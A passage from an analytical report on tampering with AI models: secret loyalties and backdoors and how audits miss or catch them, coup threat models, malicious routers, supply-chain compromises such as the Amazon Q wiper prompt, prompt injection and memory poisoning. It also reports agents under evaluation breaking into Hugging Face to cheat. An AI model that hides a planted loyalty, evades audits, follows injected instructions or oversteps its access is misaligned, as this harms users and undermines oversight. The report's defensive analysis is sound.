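| Looks for opportunities all the time | A news assistant leaves one company's scandals out of every summary | An agent considers in every task how it could help a president stay in office |

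The example at the top left is almost an ordinary backdoor, and an auditor who found the cue could reproduce the behaviour at will. The example at the bottom right has no fixed cue or response for an auditor to look for, and each of the model's actions might look like an honest judgement. It is also much harder to create, because the model would have to apply the loyalty sensibly in situations its training never covered. None of the published experiments described here has produced a model like this.

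Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model, to favour one politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act on them. Otherwise it was meant to behave like a normal assistant.

In new test conversations, the loyalty activated 70.0% of the time in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 69.5% in the 7-billion model and 70.0% in the 32-billion model. It activated at most 2.5% of the time in similar conversations without the right cue, and at most 1% of the time for other politicians. An ordinary user would be very unlikely to come across it.

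Lamerton and Roger then audited the models by questioning alone. They used five techniques, including asking directly about hidden loyalties and supplying the first words of a confession for the model to continue. They also varied what the auditor knew.

| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate in the three main models |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
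| The cue that activates this loyalty | 0% |
| The politician who benefits | 17% |

Each rate comes from only 30 answers, so 17% means five answers. That rate is less discouraging than it looks, because an auditor can ask repeatedly. At 17% per answer, 25 independent tries would give a 99% chance of at least one revealing answer. An auditor with a list of 200 plausible beneficiaries could ask a model 30 questions about each, 6,000 in all, at little cost.

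That calculation is too optimistic for two reasons. First, Lamerton and Roger checked every suspicious answer by hand and knew what they were looking for. A real auditor would have to decide whether an odd remark about a politician was a sign of a hidden loyalty. Second, in models trained on a mixture with a smaller share of poisoned conversations, the highest rate was 3%, or one answer in 30, even though the loyalty still activated in 56–65% of suitable conversations.

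Petri, an automated auditor that holds long conversations with a model, could not reliably tell the loyal models from untouched ones until it was given both the beneficiary and the cue. Even then, people who read the transcripts found loyal behaviour in 40–50% of conversations with the three trained models, but also in 70% of those with the smallest untouched model, which apparently encouraged extremists without any special training. Auditors therefore need to compare a suspect model with a clean one, and to repeat the test with other names in place of the beneficiary's.

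### Screening the training data

Lamerton and Roger had better results when they examined the data instead of the model. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, to rate 100 randomly chosen training conversations from 1 to 5 for how worrying they were, and repeated this for several data mixtures.

| Share of poisoned conversations | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, actually poisoned |
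|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Samples of 100 conversations from these mixtures would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned ones respectively, so the screen gave its highest rating to between a third and a half of them. That is enough to alert a developer, since finding one poisoned conversation would justify searching the rest of the data. But the counts are so small that one more or one fewer would change the percentages considerably.

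Screening would be much harder in the larger data set used for the first phase of a model's training. In each of these samples, the screen wrongly gave its top rating to two of the harmless conversations, or about 2%. If the 260 billion tokens in the largest experiment by Souly and colleagues came in documents as long as the poisoned ones, there would be about 155 million documents. A 2% error rate would produce about three million false alarms, and the developer would have to find at most 250 poisoned documents among them. A sample of 100 documents would almost certainly contain none of the poisoned ones.

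Secret loyalties may be easier to screen for than simple backdoors because they seem to need more training data. Under the same training conditions, a backdoor with a fixed trigger and response worked every time after fewer than 1,000 examples, while the secret loyalty needed about 60,000 conversations to reach 70%. The training data also has to teach the model something about the loyalty's beneficiary, so a screen may be able to search for the beneficiary's name. But Lamerton and Roger warn that other researchers have transmitted preferences through data that looks innocent, and a screen that finds nothing would not rule out a loyalty taught this way.

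### What auditors find when they can look inside

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues organised a game that is the best-known test of whether auditors can find a model's hidden objective. One team trained a model to pursue an objective it would not admit to, and four other teams had three days to identify that objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. Lamerton and Roger, summarising this work, add that direct questioning never succeeded under realistic conditions, but that tools that break a model's internal calculations into recognisable concepts could recover the objective.

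With only four teams, differences in skill could have affected the outcome. The game also doesn't show how much each kind of access contributed, because the successful teams had both. A team that finds the documents used to plant an objective can tell what they are about by reading them, even without understanding the weights.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model with different sets of tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

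The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. A second AI model wrote varied text openings, and the agent studied how the suspect model continued them, which did not require access to the weights. Tools that examined the model's internal calculations helped with some models but made no difference or made results worse with others. One of these tools, which was supposed to make the model more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

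This seems to conflict with the auditing game, but the tests differed in important ways. None of the AuditBench tools gave the agent the training data. The agent was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and it often made poor use of the evidence its tools found. Some of the 14 behaviours, such as flattery, showed up in everyday answers, so questioning was more likely to reveal them than Lamerton and Roger's narrow loyalty. Together, the results suggest that access to the weights helps only auditors who know how to use it, and that access to the training data may matter more.

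Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time with models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. It was of little use with the most resistant models, which had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing. A real attacker would presumably choose a method that is hard to audit, so the average of 58% is probably too high for deliberate sabotage.

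### Scanners that search for triggers

An auditor with the weights can also search for a trigger automatically. The scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 relies on three traits its researchers found in backdoored models. These models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor, and can be prompted to repeat parts of them. When the trigger appears, the model attends to it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its answer becomes unusually predictable. Approximate versions of the trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't need to find the exact phrase.

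The scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious fragments, and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. It needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reported few false alarms.

The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports a harder test, in which the trigger made models write many kinds of insecure code. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models, but not all. Microsoft says the scanner may miss other kinds of backdoor and recommends it only as one defence among several. It is poorly suited to finding a loyalty that depends on the meaning of a conversation, since there may be no fixed phrase to reconstruct.

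Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation in their own backdoored model, so the scanner's starting point can fail. Their method trains a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal calculations on ordinary prompts. The imitation never learns the hidden behaviour, because ordinary prompts don't trigger it. The auditor then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and looks for the ones where the two models' calculations differ most.

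One of their test models quoted Voldemort when a user was obsessive about Harry Potter. Prompts close to the trigger also produced larger differences than unrelated ones, so the auditor could work towards the trigger without knowing what it was. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by how suspicious they looked. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the better version of their method scored 0.78 for this backdoor, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a reconstruction of Hubinger's backdoor, it scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order.

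They also tried training a model to escape this method, and could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. This is encouraging, but they tested only one natural way of adapting the attack. They also made sure the prompts included a few subjects close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain them, which may not be true for an obscure trigger.

### Could a hidden loyalty help someone seize power?

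Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought that AI could enable a small group to seize power. In the past, anyone planning a coup needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and many coups failed because enough of them refused. If AI systems take over much of their work, fewer people will be able to refuse. If the systems were secretly loyal to the plotter, the plotter could keep control of them while everyone else believed they served the state.

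The danger would grow if AI systems helped build their successors. A loyal model that wrote training data for new models or tested them might pass its loyalty on to them, so one act of tampering could affect several generations.

This argument depends on steps that no experiment has shown. The loyalty would have to survive later training and work reliably in situations that the plotter could not rehearse openly. If a plan needed ten systems to act, and each independently did so 70% of the time, all ten would act in fewer than 3% of attempts. A plotter might need less reliability if, for example, a model that advised officials gave slightly slanted advice for years, but this would give the plotter much less power than command of an army.

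Deliberate loyalties are also probably easier to defend against than accidental misalignment, in which a model picks up harmful goals that nobody intended. An accidental goal could be almost anything, whereas only a limited number of people and governments have both a motive and the means to plant a loyalty. The ICML position paper calls this a "tractable defensive foothold". Tampering with a model requires changing its data, code or weights, which may leave a record. The threat of prison may deter the people involved. They also have to instil one particular goal correctly, which is difficult.

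However, a human attacker can study the auditors' methods and keep adjusting the model until it passes their tests. The records and reviews also help much less if the attacker runs the company that keeps them. A junior employee has to get the change past colleagues, while a chief executive might be able to order them to make it, reassign anyone who objects, and decide what outside auditors may see. The threat of punishment also does little to deter an attacker who expects to control the courts afterwards.

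The claim that secret loyalties are easier to defend against is therefore convincing when outsiders or low-ranking staff try to plant them. It is much less convincing when the attempt comes from a developer's leaders, or from a government that can give those leaders orders. These groups are also the most able to use a loyal model to seize power. The useful safeguards against them are ones they do not control, such as auditors with a legal right to the weights and training records, or a rule that several independent people must approve each change.

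### From small models to the largest ones

Most of these experiments used models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, which are far less capable than Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of the results probably carry over to these more capable models. Souly and colleagues found no sign that the number of poisoned documents needed rose as models grew about twentyfold, and the loyalty studied by Lamerton and Roger activated equally often in models that differed in size by about the same factor. These trends may well continue in larger models, but neither study can show that they do.

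The proofs don't depend on a model's size in the same way. The 2022 theorem about questioning applies to a classifier of any size, and a developer's ability to run extra code beside a model does not decrease with the model's size. The theorem does not establish whether anyone could plant an equally well-hidden backdoor in the weights of a large language model without an expert noticing.

Results on how hard it is to install a hidden behaviour are less certain to carry over to commercial models. Researchers usually fine-tune a finished model and test it soon afterwards, whereas a commercial model goes through much more training between pretraining on web text and release. That training might erase a backdoor, as training on clean text partly did in Souly and colleagues' experiments, or leave it in place, as in Hubinger's. But a stronger model already contains more information about any well-known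 beneficiary, so it might need fewer examples to learn what would help them.

A more capable model may detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour, which would make questioning it less informative. But auditors can use more capable models too, which may make audits easier. AuditBench used a small agent that failed to follow up good evidence, and a better agent might not have that weakness.

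Repeating the auditing game on a model close to the current frontier would answer more of these questions than another small experiment. Several teams would need to audit the same model with different access: only the ability to question it, only its weights, only its training data, or all three. Some of the models should have no hidden objective, so that the organisers could count false positives as well as successes. Only a developer could supply such models, and the result would be more credible if someone else planted the objectives and chose the teams.

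## Tampering by outsiders in the field

Outsiders have tampered with AI systems that people use in their daily work. In the well-documented cases, they targeted the messages, software and documents around a model, which are much easier to reach than its weights. Many wanted passwords or money, but their access would often have let them change the model's answers too.

### Messages on their way to and from a model

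Liu and colleagues measured how often routers tamper with the traffic they carry. They bought access to 28 routers from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They opened an account on each router and used it to run a coding agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage harmful software can do. The sandbox executed every command the router returned and recorded changed files and unexpected network connections. The team also sent planted credentials through the routers, such as keys to Amazon cloud accounts that nobody else had reason to use.

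Nine routers, one paid and eight free, inserted malicious code into the commands. In 17 cases, all involving free routers, someone later used a planted Amazon key that the router had handled. Someone also emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet, which held less than $50.

Two of the nine routers hid their tampering. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, describes one that tampered only after a customer's first 50 requests, so a trial of ten requests would have shown nothing wrong. The other inserted code only when the agent could run commands without asking and the project was written in Rust or Go. Nine is a minimum, since other routers may tamper only under conditions that the tests never met.

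The sample came mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities and left out the routers that companies run for their own staff. It also provides little evidence on whether paid routers are safer, because one bad router in 28 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%.

Wu and colleagues got a more reassuring result in November. They screened 3,332 responses from their 20 relays and found no confirmed cases of injected code. This is consistent with the earlier study, because if 2% of relays injected code, a random sample of 20 would contain none of them about two times in three (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). Wu and colleagues also sent simple, separate requests, and they acknowledge that some attacks may start only in longer conversations or when credentials are present.

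Customers may not know whose routers handle their messages, because they choose only the first one. A reseller may buy from a wholesaler that sends requests through yet another router. Liu and colleagues set up poorly protected relays as decoys, and other people's traffic soon began to flow through them. The decoys received 440 coding sessions and 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without asking its user, so a malicious relay could have taken control of the user's machine by altering a single command. These users ended up on insecure relays, so they may be less careful than most programmers.

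The router can do this without breaking encryption, because it has to decrypt each message to forward it. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rewriting the Response Path* that customers who let a router read their messages have not agreed to let it change them. Current software doesn't separate these two permissions, and an agent executes any command in the right format, whoever wrote it.

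Luo and colleagues tested how well a router could hide such a change. They took real bug fixes for Django, a widely used tool for building websites, and altered the code on its way from the model to the agent. In 69.0% of cases the altered fix passed the public tests but failed a hidden security check. The agent reported success, and a programmer who relied on the tests would have accepted the code. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* describes a similar experiment with 400 malicious changes and four coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. Without extra protection, the agents stopped none of the attacks.

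Customers can add some protection themselves. Liu and colleagues built a filter that let an agent download only from listed websites and install only listed packages. On artificial test data, it blocked every ordinary attack and wrongly stopped 1% of harmless commands. But attackers who knew about the filter got past it every time.

### Signed answers and sealed routers

A developer could prevent undetected changes by signing its answers. In the design by Luo and colleagues, the developer's server takes the parts of the answer that the agent will execute, converts them to a standard form and signs them with a secret key. The router forwards the answer and the signature. Before the agent acts, a small program on the customer's computer converts the parts it receives to the same form and checks the signature with the developer's public key. If the router has changed a command, the check fails.

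The signature doesn't cover the rest of the message because even routers that don't tamper with answers often change its format, so signing everything would make the program reject many genuine answers. The program also has to reject unsigned answers, since a router could otherwise remove the signature. When Luo and colleagues installed the system on a popular open-source router, it rejected every altered answer and no genuine ones, and added 0.0167% to the response time. Email services already use a similar method, called DKIM, to check that a message came from the domain it names.

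A router could also alter the customer's question and return a genuine answer to the altered question. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) therefore proposes a signature that covers both the request and the answer. When an answer arrives in pieces, each piece's fingerprint is used to calculate the next, so removing, adding or reordering a piece breaks the chain. Guan notes that the signature doesn't prove that the answer is true, that the developer added no hidden prompt, or that a particular set of weights produced the answer. A developer could secretly serve a weaker model and still sign its answers.

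The other defence is the attested enclave router built by Xie and colleagues, whose operator can't read or change the text. In their tests it blocked rewritten commands, swapped software packages, attacks that waited for a trigger, and the copying of passwords. The sealed program has only 851 lines of code, which makes it practical to inspect. Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in it and asked two commercial coding agents to look for them; one found eight and the other all ten. The operator can still see the length and timing of messages, and the design doesn't protect against attacks on the hardware.

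| | Answers signed by the developer | Router on attested hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to adopt it | The developer and the customer | The router's operator and the customer |
| Router rewrites a command | The customer's software rejects it | The operator can't reach the text |
| Router copies a password from a request | No protection, unless the customer also encrypts the message for the developer | The operator can't read it |
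| Developer serves a weaker model | No protection | No protection |

Both defences exist mainly as prototypes. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* (2026) argues that a workable defence must benefit users, routers and developers alike. An honest router company might adopt attestation to win customers, but a reseller that profits from swapping models would not, so attestation works only if customers refuse to use routers without it. Refusing is hard for people who use a reseller because it is cheap or because they have no other access to a model.

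### Software around the model

A customer who connects directly to the developer still depends on the software that makes the connection. In July 2025 an intruder changed the program that connects Visual Studio Code, a popular editor for programmers, to Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q.

According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the system that built the extension held an access token with more permissions than it needed. An intruder used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public source code, and Amazon's release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports that someone who claimed responsibility told the news site 404 Media that they had submitted a change from outside on 13 July and received "admin credentials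 on a silver platter". The malicious code was a prompt telling the assistant to delete data.

Amazon's checks failed to catch the altered version, which it released on 17 July. The company learned of the problem only when security researchers alerted it on 23 July, according to mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025), and it released a clean version the next day. AWS found that the attacker's syntax error had kept the malicious code from running, so no customer lost anything. The extension had been installed more than 964,000 times over its whole history, but AWS did not publish how many people had installed the altered version, 1.84.0.

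In March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. LiteLLM is free software that lets a program reach many developers' models through one interface, and many companies use it to run their own router. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its own code and that attackers had already compromised. LiteLLM's build system automatically fetched the latest version of Trivy and ran it in the environment that held the passwords for publishing new releases. The attackers used those passwords to upload the malicious versions. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* gives a different cause, an attack that tricks an installer into fetching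 the wrong package, but PyPI's account agrees with LiteLLM's.

The malicious versions searched each computer for passwords, cloud credentials and access keys, and sent them to the attackers. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the company's public source code was clean, so programmers who read it would have found nothing wrong. The published accounts do not mention any altered answers, but one version hid its code in the part of LiteLLM that handles every request and response, where an attacker could also have rewritten them.

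FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes an attack that the company discovered because of a bug in the malware. The malicious package reached one of the company's machines as a component of a plugin for the coding assistant Cursor. The malware started a new copy of itself each time Python started, and each copy started another, until the machine crashed. An engineer used Claude Code to find the cause, and the company reported it. Hundreds of bot accounts then flooded the public discussion with spam.

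FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 46,996 downloads of the two versions in 46 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives more than 119,000 over two hours and 32 minutes. Most of the difference comes from the longer period, and PyPI's figure is probably better because PyPI removed the packages. Neither figure counts victims, since automated systems may download the same package many times a day. LiteLLM's ready-made server package was safe because it used fixed versions of its components.

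Many programmers never chose to install the new version. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that relied on LiteLLM, and 88% of them would have accepted a malicious version. PyPI recommends that programmers record the exact version and fingerprint of each package they use, and wait perhaps three days before installing a new release. Waiting three days would have protected everyone from the LiteLLM attack, but not from Amazon's altered extension, which was available for six days before researchers reported it.

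Running LiteLLM on one's own computers avoids relying on an unknown operator, but the software can still have security flaws. Crosley describes one, fixed in August 2026, that let any logged-in user make LiteLLM send its developer credentials to an address the user chose.

### What a model reads and remembers

An attacker can also influence a model without changing any software. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that material. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise a web page that contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's emails. Developers train models to ignore such instructions, but models sometimes follow them anyway.

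In 2026 tests by Luo and colleagues, prompt injection misdirected agents on 42.6% of tasks in a collection designed to measure such attacks. Rewriting the model's answer at the router succeeded on 89.1%. A model may reject an injected instruction when it reads it, but it never sees the changes a router makes to its answer afterwards. The 42.6% is a laboratory success rate and doesn't measure how often users encounter these attacks.

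AWS acknowledged in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) that a malicious file could make two of its coding assistants run commands, in some cases without asking the user. The attacks only worked if the user had a chat open and gave the assistant access to the file. Some used invisible control characters, so a user who read the file first might still have missed them.

The effects can last much longer if an agent keeps notes between tasks or searches a collection of documents before it answers. Suppose an office assistant reads a supplier's web page in March and stores a planted note that the supplier's invoices need no approval. In June it may approve a false invoice because of that note, even if the page has since disappeared. In this kind of attack, called memory poisoning, the user sees only a bad decision, with nothing suspicious in the current conversation.

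*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) describes experiments with 18 models in which the researchers planted instructions in a document in an agent's knowledge base. The attacker did not have to contact the agent and could wait for an ordinary user's question to bring up the document. The researchers kept the malicious text in a single passage to make the agent more likely to retrieve it. Their tests are therefore better evidence of what an agent does after it finds a poisoned document than of how often it would find one.

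Agents that keep memories need a record of where each memory came from, so that their owners can delete everything from a bad source. Such a record helps only after someone has identified the source as bad. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists several recent proposals for protecting agents' memories, including one that tracks the origin of stored information.

The same survey cites a 2026 report by the security company Koi Research of 341 malicious "skills", which are packages of instructions and sometimes code that users add to an agent. This figure doesn't show how many people installed them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* warns that a single harmful skill can reach every agent that automatically installs skills from a shared collection. Checking a skill file's fingerprint doesn't help, because the file is exactly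 what its author published, and the harm comes from what its text leads the agent to do.

### The claim about DeepSeek's training data

IAPS states as fact that Pliny the Liberator used public text to plant a weakness in DeepSeek's R1 model. If that is true, one person working alone deliberately altered a leading developer's model from outside the company.

The public evidence is thin. IAPS relies on an article co-written by Pliny, who takes credit for the attack. In an earlier post, Banerjee, the IAPS report's lead author, used a different example, xAI's Grok 4. xAI collects training data from X, where so many of Pliny's tricks for getting past safety rules had appeared that a short prompt containing Pliny's name was enough to switch off Grok's safeguards. Banerjee considered this an accident. He added that Pliny might have been secretly poisoning public code repositories, but said he knew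 of no evidence for it.

Banerjee may have learned of the DeepSeek case between writing the post and the report. But a successful trick doesn't prove that planted text caused the weakness. R1 might be easy to fool with many similar prompts, including ones that Pliny never published. A version of the model with web search might also find the planted text while answering, without having learned it in training.

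Researchers could test these explanations because DeepSeek published R1's weights. They could run the model without internet access and compare its responses to the planted phrases and to similar phrases that had never appeared online. If only the planted phrases worked, the claim would be much stronger. Only DeepSeek could prove that the text was in the training data, which it has not published.

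In laboratory experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, which makes the claim plausible. But Pliny's text would also have had to pass DeepSeek's filters, and its effect would have had to last through the later stages of training.

A much larger campaign seems to have achieved little. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 Russian websites, has published millions of articles that seem designed to be collected by AI developers. According to Banerjee, a preliminary study found that only 5% of chatbot answers repeated disinformation. The few answers that referred to Pravda sites were nearly all about narrow topics with little reliable coverage, and the chatbots may have found those sites through web search. Changing a model's general political outlook is probably harder than teaching it to respond to one rare phrase, because many other texts discuss the same political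 subjects.

### Stealing weights and altering them

Attackers can also target the systems where developers and platforms store their models. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share open-weight models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a multi-day attack that the agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board. The agents were trying to cheat in their evaluation, but an intruder with other aims might use such access to replace models that many people download.

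Stealing a model's weights and altering them pose different dangers. A thief gets a copy that works without the developer's filters and can retrain it to remove its safeguards, but the developer's customers still use the original model. If an attacker alters the original weights, every customer then uses the altered model, even if nothing was stolen. A developer can make theft harder by limiting how much data leaves its computers, because a large model's weights fill an enormous file, but this limit doesn't stop someone from sending in a small amount of poisoned data.

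The best-known security standard for model weights deals with theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), from the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by which attackers a developer should be able to keep out.

| Level | Attackers the developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees |
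| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

RAND's recommendations include keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access, making it harder to copy weights out through the software that uses them, and checking for threats among staff. The highest security levels would need much more investment, and probably government help. Some of these measures also make tampering harder, because an intruder who can't reach the weights can't change them. But a developer could meet every requirement for preventing theft and still train its next model on poisoned data. IAPS found no comparable set of levels for protection against alteration.

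Banerjee considers training data the most important thing to protect, because crude changes to finished weights are fairly easy to detect. Developers save copies of a model throughout training and record how well each one performs, so a sudden drop would stand out to anyone who checked, though Banerjee suspects that some developers are in too much of a hurry to check. An intruder could also leave the training data alone and replace the weights on the computers that serve customers with a poisoned version prepared elsewhere. To catch this, a developer can keep a signed record of how it trained the model and regularly compare the fingerprint of the weights in use with the one on record. Customers of a hosted model can't make this comparison without attestation.

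If a developer has signed a fingerprint of an open-weight model's files, people who download the model can check whether the files have been changed since, because changed files no longer match the signed fingerprint. Users have to get the developer's public key from somewhere the attacker doesn't control, because an attacker who can replace both the model and the key on a download page can make a false signature look valid.

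A signature does not protect against a flaw that existed before the developer signed the model. If training on poisoned documents had created a backdoor, the developer would unknowingly sign the backdoored model, and every later signature check would succeed. A stranger who retrains a public model to behave badly can also sign the result. That signature correctly identifies the stranger, which helps only users who know whom to trust.

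The signing key also needs protection. After the March attack, LiteLLM began signing its ready-made server packages so that users could detect releases published with stolen passwords. If it had already been signing them in March but had stored the key with its passwords, the attackers could have signed their malicious versions too.

### How much the lack of confirmed cases proves

There is no publicly confirmed case of an outsider breaking into a leading developer and altering a model's weights. The Grok 4 episode comes closest to outside influence on a leading model's weights, but it involved no break-in and apparently no intent to cause harm.

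The lack of any report of such an attack is more reassuring if these attacks are likely to become public. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 10% chance that one has happened. If nine in ten such attacks would become public, the lack of a report should lower that estimate to about 1%. If only one in five would, the estimate should fall to about 8%.

The second assumption seems more realistic. The LiteLLM attack was discovered quickly because a bug crashed a computer. A model with altered weights could keep working normally for everyone who didn't use the trigger. A developer that discovered the change would have commercial reasons to repair it quietly, and attackers rarely disclose methods they want to reuse. Banerjee gives the example of Stuxnet, malware widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which damaged Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings.

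Attackers' incentives are a better reason to think that such attacks are rare. A criminal can use a malicious software package to collect thousands of passwords in a few hours, then sell them. Altering a leading model's weights would require getting access to well-guarded computers and making a change that the developer's tests don't catch, and there would be no obvious buyer. States have more patience and stronger motives, and they are also the attackers most able to avoid leaving evidence.

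## What would make users less dependent

Users can most fully end their dependence on an AI developer by downloading an open-weight model and running it on their own computers. Many will find this too expensive, or the model too weak, for some of their work. For that work, they need a second supplier, a better contract, or legal rights against their current supplier.

### Keeping a copy of a model

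A downloaded copy of an open-weight model is a dependable base that providers "can't change or deprecate", according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

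But the developer can't repair a flaw in a user's own copy, the way a host could repair a model it runs. The user's staff also have to protect the computers the model runs on, and AI is reducing the time they have to install security updates. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each (*Open-weight models*).

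Anyone who has the weights can also remove the model's safeguards, at a computing cost of a few thousand dollars according to the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026). AISI found that the safeguards of recent open-weight models hardly hindered its hacking tests even when left in place. Weak or missing safeguards mainly endanger people other than the owner of the copy.

Agents built on open-weight models used to be much easier to hijack with instructions hidden in an email or document. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents using leading American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 published attacks hijacked that newer open-weight model. When an automated attacker adapted its attempts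 to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American hosted ones. The adaptive test covered only one task, so it is weak evidence of general resistance. Still, the results suggest that the earlier weakness came from how DeepSeek trained its models, not from publishing the weights.

Independence can also cost more than it first appears. AISI ran simulated attacks on a company network, using up to 100 million tokens each. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These prices are for hosted models, so a customer who pays them still depends on a supplier. If a company instead rented a server for $25 an hour to run GLM-5.2, it would pay $18,000 for a 30-day month, even if the server were idle at night. The same money would buy about 39 billion tokens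 at the hosted price. A company that uses fewer tokens than that would pay more than it would for the hosted model, even before hiring anyone to maintain the server. It would also still depend on the cloud company that owns the machine.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

Estimates of how far the best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones range from two months to ten. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results, published in April 2026, put V4 Pro level with American models that were about two months old. CAISI (2026) tested the same model and found it about eight months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and a few were private, so developers could not have trained on those questions. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern across 17 tests, with open-weight models 8–10 months behind on private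 tests and 4–6 months behind on public ones.

To combine its tests, CAISI used a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model has an even chance when its ability equals the difficulty. CAISI then converts ability into points, with 400 extra points meaning ten times better odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a difference of 460 points, or about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

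The gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek depended on the task. Both solved 96% of the problems from a university's mathematics contest for school pupils, but on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek 44%. A company that wants to become independent should therefore test models on its own tasks before relying on average benchmark scores.

| Who measured it | Models and abilities | Months behind the best hosted models |
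|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro, general ability | About 2 |
| CAISI | V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January, general ability | 4 on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, hacking | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 |

In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on Arena, a popular model ranking, and cost 40% less. This did not put Kimi level with the leaders, because Fable 5 had already replaced Opus 4.8 as Anthropic's best public model. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best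 American models. That test measured only hacking, so it doesn't contradict the ranking, and Kimi may well be good enough for people who mostly want text.

### The dispute over Chinese models

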